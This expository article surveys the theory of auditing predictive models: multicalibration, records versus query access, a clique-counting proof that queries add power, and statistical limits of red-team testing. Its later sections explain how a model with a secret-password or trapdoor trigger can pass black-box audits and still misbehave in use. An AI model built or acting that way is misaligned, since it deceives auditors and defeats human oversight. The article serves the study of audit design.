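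Dwork and colleagues mention a more extreme case, in which everyone's true probability is again one half but the program predicts 0 or 1 for each person, apparently at random. These predictions still satisfy multiaccuracy for any collection of reasonably simple groups. An auditor who had the predictions would notice the problem at once, because half of them turn out wrong despite being stated with certainty.

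### The cost of checking

Dwork and colleagues round predictions to $m$ evenly spaced values before relating sample access to multicalibration. If the predictions are multicalibrated to within $\varepsilon/4$ over the groups derived from the tests, no test has an advantage above $\varepsilon$. The converse is more demanding, because guaranteeing multicalibration to within $\alpha$ requires every advantage to stay below $\alpha^2\gamma/m$, where $\gamma$ is the smallest group's share of the population. With ten prediction values, a tolerance of 0.05 and groups as small as a tenth of the population, this limit is 0.000025. It is so low because the people in one group who receive one prediction value may make up only one in 2,000 of the population. Estimating their outcome rate to within five percentage points takes about 400 of them, so the auditor would need about 800,000 records to check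 that one combination.

However, the records don't have to contain much. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) restates the equivalence for a test that uses only the prediction, the outcome and whether the individual belongs to the group. A company worried about privacy could remove everything else, provided the auditor has chosen the groups beforehand and trusts the company to label correctly who belongs to them.

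Some auditors also don't need to test for full multicalibration. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) considers tests that compare the loss from acting on the model's predictions with the loss from following another decision rule, and check whether the comparison gives the same result on real and simulated outcomes. A model passes these tests exactly when its averages are correct within groups and it is calibrated over the whole population. An auditor concerned only with such losses can therefore skip the check at each prediction value within each group, which requires the most records.

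Many models give almost every individual a different score, such as 0.7312, which leaves only one outcome to compare with each score. The *expected calibration error*, a common summary, averages the gap between each prediction and the outcome rate among those who receive it. According to *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025), no finite number of records is enough to audit this error in general. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) finds that an auditor can test it only for models whose predictions are piecewise constant, which excludes standard logistic regression. For other models, the auditor can round the scores and measure the error, but this certifies the rounded scores instead of the ones the company uses. The alternative is to use a measure that finite data can test, such as the distance from the model to the nearest perfectly calibrated one.

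Adding tests, by contrast, requires few extra records. The number of records needed grows with the logarithm of the number of tests, as $\log(|\mathcal{A}|/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, where $\delta$ is the chance of error. Under standard bounds, an auditor needs about 18,000 records to estimate how often a single test returns 1 on real outcomes, to within 0.01 and with a 5 per cent chance of error. For a million tests at once, the auditor needs about 88,000. These figures hold only if the auditor fixes the tests in advance and the company did not build the model from the same records, since a model can fit its training data and fail on new cases.

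Even with enough records, the auditor may be unable to do the computation. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, considers how a regulator would estimate the multicalibration error of a model that somebody else trained when there are too many groups to list, such as all the groups that a small decision tree could define from patients' features. Suppose the regulator has a fast search routine that finds the worst-affected group once it is told, for each prediction value, whether to look for predictions that are too high or too low. With ten prediction values there are 1,024 combinations to try, and with a hundred there are about $10^{30}$. Okoroafor proves that for some families of groups, no efficient method can even approximate the error unless efficient methods exist for a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none.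 Training a multicalibrated model is feasible for the same families, so it can take less computation than checking a model that somebody else trained.

A regulator could accept a rougher estimate, since for a hundred prediction values, fewer than 400 searches give the error to within about a factor of ten. Or the regulator could require a stricter property, *swap multicalibration*, which adds up the error of the worst group at each prediction value, even when these are different groups. Checking this takes only 200 searches but needs more records. A model that passes the stricter check also has the ordinary property, but a model that fails may still have it. For a rule that many auditors must apply, the stricter property seems the better choice.

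### A model that passes every test of a given size

Dwork and colleagues measure the size of a test or model by the number of elementary logical operations in a circuit that computes it. They prove that any real-world process, however complicated, has a predictor of size $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ that passes every sample-access test of size $s$, meaning that no such test has an advantage above $\varepsilon$.

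The proof gives an algorithm for building the predictor. The algorithm starts by predicting 0.5 for everybody and searches for a test with an advantage above $\varepsilon$. If it finds one, it takes the individuals for whom the test's answer depends on the outcome, moves their predictions by half the advantage in the direction that reduces the discrepancy, and searches again. It stops when there is no such test.

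In the example above, the test for a prediction of 0.8 with a positive outcome would lower those predictions by 0.075, to 0.725. The mean squared distance between the predictions and the true probabilities would fall from 0.09 to about 0.07. The procedure starts by predicting 0.5 for everybody, which makes this distance at most 0.25. Every correction reduces it by at least $\tfrac{3}{4}\varepsilon^2$, so the procedure stops after at most $1/(3\varepsilon^2)$ rounds, or 133 rounds for $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Each round adds two copies of a test and a little arithmetic to the model, which ends up a few hundred times as large as a single test.

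A company could learn such a model from data. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) gives a method for any finite family of tests of this kind. The method needs about $1/\varepsilon^3$ records for multicalibration over a moderate number of groups, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is about 8,000 records for $\varepsilon = 0.05$. No method can do this with substantially fewer records.

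The size bound does not depend on the true process. Suppose survival depends on an interaction between thousands of genes that would take $10^{15}$ operations to compute, while the auditor's tests use at most a million. Some model that uses a few hundred million operations passes all of those tests, although it may be badly wrong about individual patients. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the recipe is a way of training a model until it passes the available checks. Dwork and colleagues conclude that one can learn an incorrect model that efficient inspection will not expose.

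Passing is still informative, because the model has to be right on average in every sizeable group that a test of size $s$ can identify, at every common prediction value, and most small models would fail. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* adds that multicalibration over a rich family of groups, unlike calibration alone, implies low losses for decisions based on the predictions. A records audit can therefore support the claim that a model is good enough for certain decisions, but not the claim that its probability for a particular patient is correct.

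The bound applies to tests that examine one record at a time. Small advantages add up over many records, as the example with 100 records shows. Dwork and colleagues prove that if every single-record advantage is at most $\varepsilon/k$, a test that examines $k$ records together has an advantage of at most $\varepsilon$. The size bound then becomes $O(sk^2/\varepsilon^2)$, where $s$ is the size of the test on all $k$ records. For 1,000 records and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the factor multiplying $s$ rises from on the order of 400 to on the order of 400 million, so the model may no longer be small in any useful sense. The original bound still applies if an auditor uses many records only to estimate single-record advantages and accepts any below $\varepsilon$.

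Larger tests give the auditor limited help, because if the tests double in size, a model about twice as large can still pass. This proportion no longer holds once auditors may query the model. Better records may help more. If survival depends on a biopsy result that is missing from the files, no test of any size can use it. Adding the result may let a simple test expose a model that had passed. Dwork and colleagues note that the company could then correct the model for the new information by the same method.

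### Claims about the model's own decisions

Auditors also use records to check claims that concern only what a model does, not what happens afterwards. To check a company's claim that its hiring tool selects men and women at similar rates, an auditor needs the applications and the tool's decisions, but no information about the later careers of the people hired. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2026) shows that the claims of this sort that an auditor can check efficiently from a few random records are again those about averages.

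In the theoretical model of these audits, the tool is an unknown function $f$ that gives a yes or no to every string of $n$ bits. The auditor receives $m$ random strings with the function's answers. If $f$ has the property being tested, the auditor must accept with probability at least 2/3. If giving $f$ the property would require changing more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its answers, $f$ is *$\varepsilon$-far* from the property, and the auditor must reject with probability at least 2/3. If $f$ lacks the property but is not $\varepsilon$-far from it, the auditor may give either verdict, so an auditor who accepts certifies only that the tool is close to having the property.

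Blais and Yoshida (2016), in *A Characterization of Constant-Sample Testable Properties*, had solved this problem for auditors with unlimited computing power. They showed that a property is testable from a fixed number of records, however many inputs are possible, essentially when one can divide the inputs into a fixed number of parts so that the property depends only on the average answer in each part. One trivial exception is the property of differing from a particular program. It does not depend on averages, but an auditor can test for it by always accepting, because no program is far from having it.

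In their result, sorting even one input into the correct part might take time exponential in $n$. Dwork and Tankala show that if a small circuit can test the property from few records, then a small circuit can also do the sorting, again up to functions that are close to having the property. Conversely, an auditor who can sort the records efficiently can estimate the average answer in each part and use those estimates to decide whether the property holds. The first direction is harder to prove and relies on *supersimulators*, small models that fool tests much larger than themselves.

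Intuitively, a small random sample rarely contains two inputs that are related in a revealing way. An auditor can count the answers for each kind of input, but the sample would look much the same if somebody shuffled the answers among inputs of the same kind.

"Few" here means up to roughly $\log n$ records, far fewer than real audits use. Beyond that the theorem is uninformative, because the number of parts in it can grow doubly exponentially with the number of records. For larger samples, Dwork and Tankala prove a weaker result, that any efficient test amounts to checking whether $f$ is indistinguishable from one of a set of fairly simple templates. Their main theorem also assumes that all inputs are equally likely. They extend one direction of it to other distributions that are known to be sufficiently spread out, but the distribution of job applicants may not be. The characterisation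 is therefore more useful for judging what kinds of claims suit a records audit than for calculating how many records one needs.

Bias audits use hiring records to measure the gap between two groups' selection rates, and this gap fits the characterisation well. The parts are the two groups, the application shows which group each person belongs to, and the gap is the difference between two averages. About 770 random applicants from each group are enough to estimate the gap to within five percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) shows that a somewhat larger sample gives an accurate estimate for all the candidate models at once, and that the sample size needed grows with the logarithm of the number of models.

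A fixed number of past records cannot always test the claim that an extra qualification never turns an acceptance into a rejection. This property is called monotonicity, and a violation is a pair of applicants in which one has every qualification the other has and more, but fares worse. Suppose the tool considers 100 yes-or-no qualifications, each equally likely to be present or absent. The chance that one of two random applicants has every qualification the other has is then less than one in a trillion, so even a million records would probably contain no such pair. Blais and Yoshida list monotonicity among the properties that no fixed number of records can test when the number of features may grow. They prove that a fixed number is enough if the tool uses a fixed number of graded features, such as years of experience and a test score.

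Past records may not be enough to check whether a tool treats men and women equally. A tool can select both at the same rate even if changing the applicant's sex would change its decision on many applications. To detect this from records, an auditor would need pairs of applications that are identical except for sex, and a random sample of detailed applications will almost never contain such a pair. An auditor who can run the tool can create one by submitting an application twice and changing only the sex.

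## The proof that asking the model questions adds power

An auditor who submits one application twice, changing only the applicant's sex, learns about the tool's decisions without needing outcomes. Under an assumption about how long it takes to count certain patterns in a network, Dwork and colleagues prove that queries can also help enormously with the medical board's question of whether predictions match reality. This is less obvious, because the real outcomes are already in the files and running the program on imaginary patients doesn't produce more of them. They construct a reality in which some models that need little computation pass every records audit of a given size but fail a fast audit that queries the model.

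### What the auditor may do

With query access, a distinguisher $A$ receives an individual $i$ and an outcome, and may also run the model $\tilde{p}$ on any individuals it chooses. The notation $A^{\tilde{p}}$ marks this ability. The model has outcome indistinguishability at this level if, for every $A$ in the class,

$$\left|\Pr[A^{\tilde{p}}(i, o^*_i) = 1] - \Pr[A^{\tilde{p}}(i, \tilde{o}_i) = 1]\right| \le \varepsilon.$$

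The file no longer has to include the prediction, because the distinguisher can get it with one query. A test now has two parameters, its size $s$ and the number of queries $q$ it makes. A query counts as a single step, however long the model takes to answer it. If the model has carried out a computation that the auditor lacks the resources to run, the auditor gets the result in one step.

The auditor can query only the model, not reality. The board may ask what the program predicts for the same woman with a smaller tumour, but not whether she would have lived. Tests that let the auditor look up entries of the real object are much harder to fool. According to *Generative Models of Huge Objects* (2023), building a model that passes them requires, in the worst case, first looking up every entry of the object.

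A query test must also use the outcome in the file. The model gives the same answers whether the outcome is real or simulated, so a test that uses only those answers has an advantage of exactly zero. Queries help here only if the auditor can learn something from the answers about what the outcome should have been.

### Counting cliques

A graph is a network of points, called vertices, some of which are linked. A clique is a set of vertices that are all linked to one another, so a clique of three is a triangle. Counting the cliques of size $k$ in a graph with $n$ vertices by checking every set of $k$ vertices takes roughly $n^k$ steps. Faster methods exist, but their running time is still $n$ raised to a power that grows in proportion to $k$.

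The number of cliques of one size follows from the numbers of cliques one size smaller. Pick a vertex $v$ and keep only its neighbours and the links between them. Call this the neighbourhood graph $G^{(v)}$. Every $j$-clique that contains $v$ leaves a $(j-1)$-clique in the neighbourhood graph, and every $(j-1)$-clique there becomes a $j$-clique when $v$ rejoins it. Adding up over all the vertices counts each $j$-clique $j$ times, once for each of its members. If $C_j(G)$ is the number of $j$-cliques in $G$, then

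$$j \cdot C_j(G) = \sum_{v} C_{j-1}(G^{(v)}).$$

In the complete graph with four vertices, every vertex is linked to every other, so the neighbours of any vertex are the other three, which form one triangle. The four neighbourhood graphs therefore contain 4 triangles in total, which is 4 times the number of 4-cliques in the graph (one). The identity also holds for triangles. Each neighbourhood graph has three links, which gives a total of 12, or 3 times the graph's four triangles.

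An auditor who could trust a model's counts of $(j-1)$-cliques could thus find the number of $j$-cliques with $n$ questions and some addition. For a graph with 1,000 vertices, preparing the questions takes on the order of $10^9$ steps, while trying every set of ten vertices would take about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$.

### The constructed reality

Dwork and colleagues use this identity to construct a population and its outcomes. Each "individual" is a graph together with a level $j$ between 1 and $k$, and all levels are equally common. The outcome depends on how many $j$-cliques the graph has and involves no randomness, so every true probability is 0 or 1.

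Each level $j$ has its own test, which outputs 0 on files from any other level. On a file from level $j$, the test computes the correct outcome by querying the model about neighbourhood graphs at level $j-1$, and outputs 1 if the outcome in the file matches. At the lowest level, the counting is trivial and the test does it without querying the model.

Past records cannot replace these questions. To check one graph, the auditor needs the counts for that graph's neighbourhood graphs. A graph with 1,000 vertices has 499,500 possible links, each either present or absent, so there are $2^{499{,}500}$ such graphs. The records will almost certainly not include the ones the auditor needs.

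Outcomes in this framework are yes or no, but a clique count may be a large number. The proof therefore uses a yes-or-no version of the counts, based on a cryptographic technique by Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin. Each case also includes a random string that selects some of the count's binary digits, and the outcome is 1 if an odd number of the selected digits are ones.

The complete graph with four vertices has four triangles, and 4 is 100 in binary. If the string selects the first two digits, the answer is 1. If it selects only the second, the answer is 0. These selections differ only in whether they include the first digit, so an auditor who gets different answers knows that the first digit is 1. Repeating this for each digit recovers the whole count. Answering the yes-or-no questions is therefore almost as hard as counting.

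### Allowing for the model's mistakes

A model can pass an audit without being right about every case, so the auditor can't assume that any given answer is correct. If an answer is a probability such as 0.8, the test rounds it to 1, but wrong answers are a bigger problem. If a model errs on 2 per cent of graphs, and the errors are independent, the chance that 1,000 answers are all correct is about one in 600 million. The errors may also not be independent, and the model could be wrong on exactly the neighbourhood graphs that the auditor needs.

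The auditor instead asks about several random-looking graphs whose counts together determine the count for the graph of interest. Each question looks like a typical case, so a model that is right about most cases will probably answer it correctly.

*The Average-Case Complexity of Counting Cliques in Erdos-Renyi Hypergraphs* (2019) gives one way of doing this, and counting triangles is a fairly simple case. Each possible link has a number, 1 if it is present and 0 if not. For each set of three vertices, the product of their three link numbers is 1 if they form a triangle and 0 if not. The sum of these products is therefore the number of triangles, and it is a polynomial of degree three in the link numbers. Along a random straight line through the point that represents the graph of interest, the polynomial is a cubic in one variable, so its values at four other points on the line determine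 its value at the graph. Each of those four points looks random when taken alone. The arithmetic takes place in a finite number system, and further steps turn the points back into ordinary graphs.

Dwork and colleagues can't rely on this version, because the share of wrong answers it tolerates is not a fixed constant. They use a method by Goldreich and Guy Rothblum that works when somewhat fewer than a quarter of the answers are wrong and needs few questions per count (a power of $\log n$). For the yes-or-no version, the limit is just under one in sixteen. The test repeats the procedure and takes the majority answer, which gives a 99 per cent probability that all $n$ counts are correct. Graphs in the constructed reality come from the same distribution as the auditor's questions, so a model that is right about most graphs is also right about most questions.

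### The induction

The proof sets the tolerance at $\varepsilon = 1/(100k)$. This is less strict than it looks, because each test covers only one of the $k$ levels, and within that level the tolerance amounts to one percentage point.

At the lowest level, every real outcome is correct, so the test outputs 1 on all the real files. If the model passes, at least 99 per cent of its simulated outcomes at that level are also correct. When the rounded prediction is wrong, the simulated outcome is wrong at least half the time, so the rounded predictions can be wrong in at most 2 per cent of cases.

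Suppose that the rounded predictions are right on at least 94 per cent of the cases at level $j-1$. An error rate of 6 per cent is just below one in sixteen, so the test for level $j$ can correct the mistakes. Whatever graph it receives, it computes the true outcome with at least 99 per cent probability, and so answers 1 on at least 99 per cent of real files at that level. If the model passes, the test must also answer 1 on at least 98 per cent of simulated files. After allowing for the test's own mistakes, fewer than 3 per cent of the simulated outcomes are wrong, which means that fewer than 6 per cent of the rounded predictions at level $j$ are wrong. The same argument then applies to level $j+1$.

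Errors do not build up from level to level, because each test corrects the answers before using them. At the top level, the same correction turns any passing model into a method for counting $k$-cliques in every graph. This method takes longer than the model by only a factor of some power of $\log n$, so if counting $k$-cliques is slow, every passing model must be slow too.

A model can't pass the tests by giving false answers that agree with one another. If it doubles both its triangle counts and its 4-clique counts, the identity between them still holds, but the test for triangles compares the model's outcomes with counts based on the level below and detects the error. The chain ends at a level whose test doesn't query the model.

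### The result and its assumption

Dwork and colleagues assume that, for some constant $\alpha > 0$, no randomised algorithm can count $k$-cliques in less than about $n^{\alpha k}$ steps. Ignoring logarithmic factors, each test runs in time $n^3$ and uses about $n$ questions. They prove that a model can pass all $k$ tests with $\varepsilon = 1/(100k)$ only if its running time is close to $n^{\alpha k}$.

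The assumption is plausible because a method for counting $k$-cliques in time $n^{o(k)}$ would refute a counting version of the exponential time hypothesis, which holds, roughly, that general logic puzzles take exponential time to solve. Each test takes only about $n^3$ steps, however large $k$ is. But under the stronger conjecture that the fastest known clique-counting algorithms are the best possible, passing the tests takes nearly as long as computing every outcome exactly.

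A variant of the theorem needs only the milder assumption that BPP ≠ PSPACE, which means that some problems solvable with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory have no polynomial-time solution, even for algorithms that make random choices. It replaces clique counting with a problem from Luca Trevisan and Salil Vadhan that also allows checking one level using the level below and correcting errors. No polynomial-time model passes in this variant, but the outcomes may take exponential time to compute, and the tolerance $\varepsilon$ has to shrink as the cases get larger. The clique version is closer to an audit that somebody could run, because for any fixed $k$ its outcomes take only polynomial time to compute and its tolerance stays fixed.

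### How large a passing model has to be

In a records audit, some model of size $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ can always pass every test of size $s$. For graphs with 1,000 vertices and $k = 10$, $s$ is about $10^9$ and $\varepsilon$ is 0.001. Ignoring constants, some model with about $10^{15}$ operations passes every records test of that size. If counting ten-cliques takes anywhere near $10^{23}$ steps, this model fails at least one query test that is no larger than the records tests.

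The procedure for building a model that passes, which corrects the predictions whenever a test finds a discrepancy, also works for query tests. It may seem circular, since the tests question a model that doesn't exist yet, but in each round they can question the current version. The difficulty is the size of the result. Each correction adds two copies of the test to the model, and every query in those copies has to become a copy of the current model. If the model has size $s^{(t)}$ after $t$ rounds, then

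$$s^{(t+1)} \le 3s + (2q+1)\, s^{(t)}.$$

With ten queries per test, the model can grow 21-fold in each round. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ there may be 133 rounds, which allows growth by a factor of $21^{133}$, or about $10^{176}$. The general bound on the model's size is $s \cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$, compared with $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ for an audit of records. Neither bound depends on how complicated reality is, so in principle a large enough model can be wrong and still pass a query audit, though a model with $10^{176}$ operations is far larger than any company could build.

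Since $k$ equals $1/(100\varepsilon)$, the clique theorem gives a lower bound on model size of $n$ to a power proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. The construction gives a larger size, which for tests with about $n$ queries is $n$ to a power proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. Both grow at least exponentially in $1/\varepsilon$, unlike the records bound, but the two proofs don't determine the exact model size needed to pass.

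### Questions asked before seeing the case

Not every use of queries gives the auditor this extra power. In what cryptographers call a "lunchtime attack", an intruder can use a machine only while its owner is away, before the message they want to read has arrived. Dwork and colleagues consider a similarly restricted auditor, who can question the model for as long as they like, with unlimited computing power, but must condense what they learn into a summary of $t$ bits. The auditor then loses access to the model and receives a file with an outcome and a prediction.

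A richer class of sample tests can detect anything that such an auditor can. A summary of $t$ bits has $2^t$ possible values, and for each value one can write a sample test with that summary built in. One of these tests is the test the auditor would have run, so if none of them has an advantage above $\varepsilon$, neither does the auditor. Each of these tests is no larger than the auditor's original test.

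With a 20-bit summary, each original test becomes about a million sample tests. Checking them all takes only about five times as many records as checking one, and the number of records needed grows roughly in proportion to the summary's length. But the auditor would have to run all million tests, whereas by asking questions in advance, the auditor could have identified the right one. Advance questions can therefore save a great deal of work, even though they don't expose any model that the larger set of sample tests would pass.

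The clique tests are powerful because their questions are chosen in response to the case. The neighbourhood graphs depend on the graph in the file, and no short summary could hold the answers for every possible graph. For the medical board, this is the difference between running the program beforehand on a standard set of imaginary patients and asking it, with a real patient's file open, about that same patient with a smaller tumour. A regulator that wants auditors to have the benefit the theorem describes has to let them keep their access to the model after they have seen the cases.

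Building information into a test also limits what questions asked in response to the case can add. Suppose the model takes $w$ operations to run. A records test of size about $s + qw$ can contain copies of the model and use them to compute the answers to all $q$ questions. So a model that passes every records test of that size also passes every query test of size $s$. This explains why the models that take little compute fail, since the usual construction produces a model larger than the tests it passes, with no guarantee against tests large enough to contain it. The result does not help an auditor who has only records, because they have no copy of the model to build into a test and could not search through all the tests of that size.

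Some models do fool tests larger than themselves. *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) proves that for any yes-or-no process there is some size $s$ at which a model of size $s$ fools every test of size up to $s^{100}$, with an advantage of at most 0.1, when the tests see no predictions. Tests of that size can contain copies of the model, so the model would also pass query audits by tests much larger than itself. This is consistent with the clique theorem because $s$ depends on the process, and for clique counting with a small enough tolerance it would have to be large. The upper limit on $s$ in this example is $n$ to the power $10^{300}$, so the result doesn't provide a way to defeat a real audit. But it rules out a general theorem that fast query tests catch every small model whatever the process.

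### Does the theorem give auditors a right to query access?

Courts in the United States often use risk scores, for instance to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Dwork and colleagues write that their result gives "scientific teeth" to the political argument that auditors of such tools should have at least query access. They reason that, with the same computing power, auditors who can query a model may be able to run much stronger tests than those who have only its past predictions.

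The theorem refutes one general claim a company might make, that a large enough file of past predictions and outcomes always lets an auditor with realistic computing power find whatever querying the model would find. That claim therefore can't justify a rule restricting every auditor to records. But the theorem only shows that records fall short of queries in some realities, and the one in the proof was constructed for the purpose. Its outcomes obey an exact identity that links each case to simpler ones, and the auditor knows the identity. Nobody has a comparable rule for deriving one defendant's behaviour from that of a thousand simpler defendants. Without one, the auditor has no reason to expect that the answers to further questions will reveal what the outcome in the file should be.

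Some real problems have a similar structure. A chess position is winning for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is losing for the opponent. If a program predicts the result of perfect play, an auditor could therefore check its prediction for one position by asking it about the positions one move later. The same approach may work for predictions in engineering or mathematics, where the answer for a whole follows from answers for its parts. The policy claim is about risk scores for people, which fit this structure much less naturally.

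The framework also requires true outcomes. An auditor of the clique model would not need to observe them, because the identity already determines them, but an auditor of a court's risk score needs a record of what defendants did. That record is incomplete, because the court can't observe whether the defendants it detained would have reoffended if released. Query access does not fill this gap, because it gives the auditor any number of further predictions but no further outcomes.

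Many of the usual reasons for wanting query access have little to do with this theorem. *Harvard professor tackles algorithms, prediction, and fairness in lecture at Northeastern*, a report by Northeastern's Khoury College on a lecture by Dwork, explains that auditors with oracle access could try an algorithm on individuals and perhaps build a discrimination case. That is a good use of queries, but an auditor who changes a defendant's race to see whether the score changes is examining the model's own behaviour. In this framework, a test that ignores the outcome has zero advantage, whatever it finds. A simpler reason to allow such an audit is that past records rarely contain the matched pairs it needs. This argument requires no assumption about cliques and applies directly to real tools.

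The theorem supports giving auditors query access rather than records alone. It gives no reason to prefer weights to queries, because its auditors catch the low-compute models without looking inside them. It would take a separate proof to show whether an auditor could catch more with a model's full description.

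## Limits on what a finite number of queries can show

Query access lets an auditor try any input, but only a finite number of them, and the answers come from the model running at the time. More queries help when the auditor wants to estimate how often something happens and can draw test inputs from real use. They help little or not at all when the test inputs differ from those in real use, when a failure depends on a secret, or when the company can change the model after the audit.

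### Rare failures

Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot $n$ randomly chosen requests and gets no harmful answer. If the true rate of harmful answers is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The auditor can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, every rate that makes this chance smaller than 5 per cent. The highest rate left is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, if none of n test queries produces a harmful answer, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is about 3/n. After 3,000 clean queries, the bound is about 0.001. If the chatbot then answers a billion requests, as many as a million harmful answers would be consistent with the test result. Lowering that number to a thousand would take three million clean queries, and lowering it to one would take three billion, which is more than the number of requests the audit was meant to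 cover. *R-BED* (2026) gives the exact numbers for 95 per cent confidence: 29 clean trials for a rate below 0.1, 299 for 0.01 and 2,995 for 0.001.

Published sets of red-team prompts, which try to provoke harmful answers, are smaller than this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight of them, the largest with 2,100 prompts. Passing every prompt in that set bounds a model's failure rate at 0.14 per cent. A model that fails once in a thousand prompts would pass all 313 prompts in another set, StrongREJECT, 73 per cent of the time.

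The rule also assumes that the test requests are independent draws from the requests the model will get in use. Red-team prompts are not a random sample of those requests, so a clean result on them bounds the failure rate only for the kinds of prompts tested.

Developers' reports often don't give enough information to apply the rule. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that "0 per cent" without a denominator may be a rounded figure, so it doesn't even establish that there were no failures. Reported denominators also count different things. An OpenAI figure covers repeated runs of one task, and an Anthropic figure counts tasks, with the model given 30 attempts at each, so neither is a number of independent requests.

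An auditor who finds failures also needs to know how likely a future session is to reveal a new kind of failure. The classical estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of trials. If 30 kinds of failure each appeared once in 3,000 sessions, about 1 per cent of future sessions would show a new kind. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops upper bounds on this probability that hold no matter when the tester decides to stop, and tries them on 4,961 coding sessions. These bounds, too, apply only to future sessions that resemble the tested ones.

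If the only obstacle is the effort of evaluating the model, the company can carry out most of the evaluations itself. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a protocol in which the company makes a claim about how often its model meets some yes-or-no criterion on test cases from an agreed generator. To verify the claim within a margin $g$, the company carries out on the order of $1/g^2$ evaluations and the auditor checks only on the order of $1/g$. For a margin of 0.01, that is roughly 10,000 evaluations for the company and 100 for the auditor, ignoring constants. This saves the auditor a lot of work if a person has to grade every answer.

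### Contexts that testing rarely reaches

Srivastava's unsafe models misbehave only in a context that is rare in testing and common in use, such as snow for a self-driving car that its developer tests mostly in dry weather and a customer drives in a snowy region. Let $\varepsilon$ be the context's share of test inputs, $\delta$ its share of inputs in use, and $L$ the extra average loss it causes, on a scale from 0 to 1. A passive auditor takes $m$ random test inputs and estimates the average loss in use. Srivastava proves that, for either the unsafe model or a safe one, the expected error is at least

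$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

The factor $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ is the chance that none of the test inputs includes the dangerous context. In that case the safe and unsafe models give the same answers, so the auditor has to make the same estimate for both. Their true losses differ by $\delta L$, so the average error over the two is at least half of that. (Srivastava's proof is a little less tight, which is why the theorem has a quarter.)

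Suppose snow occurs in one test drive in 10,000 but in half of the customer's drives, and the car makes a dangerous mistake in 20 per cent of snowy drives and in no others. The car then makes a dangerous mistake in one in ten of the customer's drives. After 1,000 random test drives, the theorem gives an expected error of at least two percentage points.

More test drives help, because after 30,000 of them the auditor has a 95 per cent chance of having met snow at least once, by the rule of three. However, the auditor still would not know how often customers drive in snow, and so could not estimate the danger in use. This is also an inefficient way to learn about snow, since an auditor who thinks of snow and can choose the conditions would probably see a dangerous mistake within 14 snowy drives.

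Srivastava's second bound concerns auditors who choose their inputs, and it rules out this shortcut by making the dangerous context unguessable. A random function marks a share $\varepsilon$ of all possible inputs as triggers, so every new query has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of hitting one, however the auditor chooses it. The expected error in the worst case is then at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon).$$

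This bound is much less alarming than the passive one because it contains $\varepsilon$ instead of $\delta$. Randomly scattered triggers are, on average, as rare in use as in testing. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $L = 1$ and 100 queries, the bound is about 0.0002, and an auditor who reported no extra danger would be wrong by about 0.001. The theorem shows that choosing queries cleverly can't find scattered failures faster than choosing them at random, but not that a model can pass such an audit and then fail often.

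Srivastava uses cryptography to get that result. Each input now has two parts, $x$ and $\pi$, and the model misbehaves when $f(\pi) = x$. The function $f$ is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret key called a trapdoor. Someone with the key can find the right $\pi$ for any $x$ and so make every input in use a trigger. An auditor who guesses has a $2^{-n}$ chance of finding a trigger with each query, where $n$ is the length of $x$ in bits.

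The proof requires that the auditor cannot compute $f$, even in the easy direction. As Srivastava acknowledges, an auditor who could do so would pick any $\pi$, compute $f(\pi)$, submit the pair and see the model misbehave. The result therefore depends on the secrecy of $f$, and the trapdoor is not really needed. A model that misbehaves whenever its input contains a secret 128-bit password would defeat the auditor equally well. An auditor who tried a billion passwords a second for ten billion years would have about one chance in a trillion of finding it, and unlimited computing power between queries would not improve the odds.

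No realistic number of queries can overcome this barrier, but it applies only if someone who knows the secret puts it into the inputs. It therefore covers deliberate backdoors that an accomplice triggers, but not ordinary gaps in testing, such as never testing a car in snow.

#### The contrasting result for white-box auditors

Srivastava sets against these limits a positive result for an auditor who can look inside the model. This auditor has a probe, a test of the model's internal state that reports whether the dangerous context is present. The probe is right with probability $\alpha_1$ when the context is present and $\alpha_0$ when it is absent, and its quality is $\gamma = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 - 1$. To estimate the average loss in use to within $\varepsilon_R$, with a chance of error of at most $\eta$, the theorem asks for

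$$m \ge \frac{18}{\gamma^2 \varepsilon_R^2}\,\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

samples from testing and as many from use. The rarity of the context in testing does not appear in the formula, and Srivastava concludes that white-box probing bypasses the black-box barrier.

The theorem assumes that the probe exists and that the auditor knows its two accuracy figures. Measuring those figures would ordinarily require examples of the dangerous context, but the auditor is assumed not to have found any.

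The more serious problem is that the result depends on samples from real use, which the black-box auditors in the earlier theorems did not have. For a probe that is right 90 per cent of the time in both cases, a tolerance of 0.05 and a 5 per cent chance of error, the formula requires about 62,000 samples of each kind. But an auditor with inputs from real use could run the model on them, score the results and take the average. By the same inequality that Srivastava uses, about 740 inputs would give the same guarantee, with no probe and no access to the model's internals. The proof also contains an algebra mistake that multiplies the estimate of the loss in the dangerous context by that context's share of use.

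The comparison is therefore between auditors with and without usage data, so it provides no evidence for or against access to weights. A theorem in favour of white-box access would have to show that an auditor can build an accurate probe without already having examples of the trigger.

#### Can tests of behaviour identify alignment?

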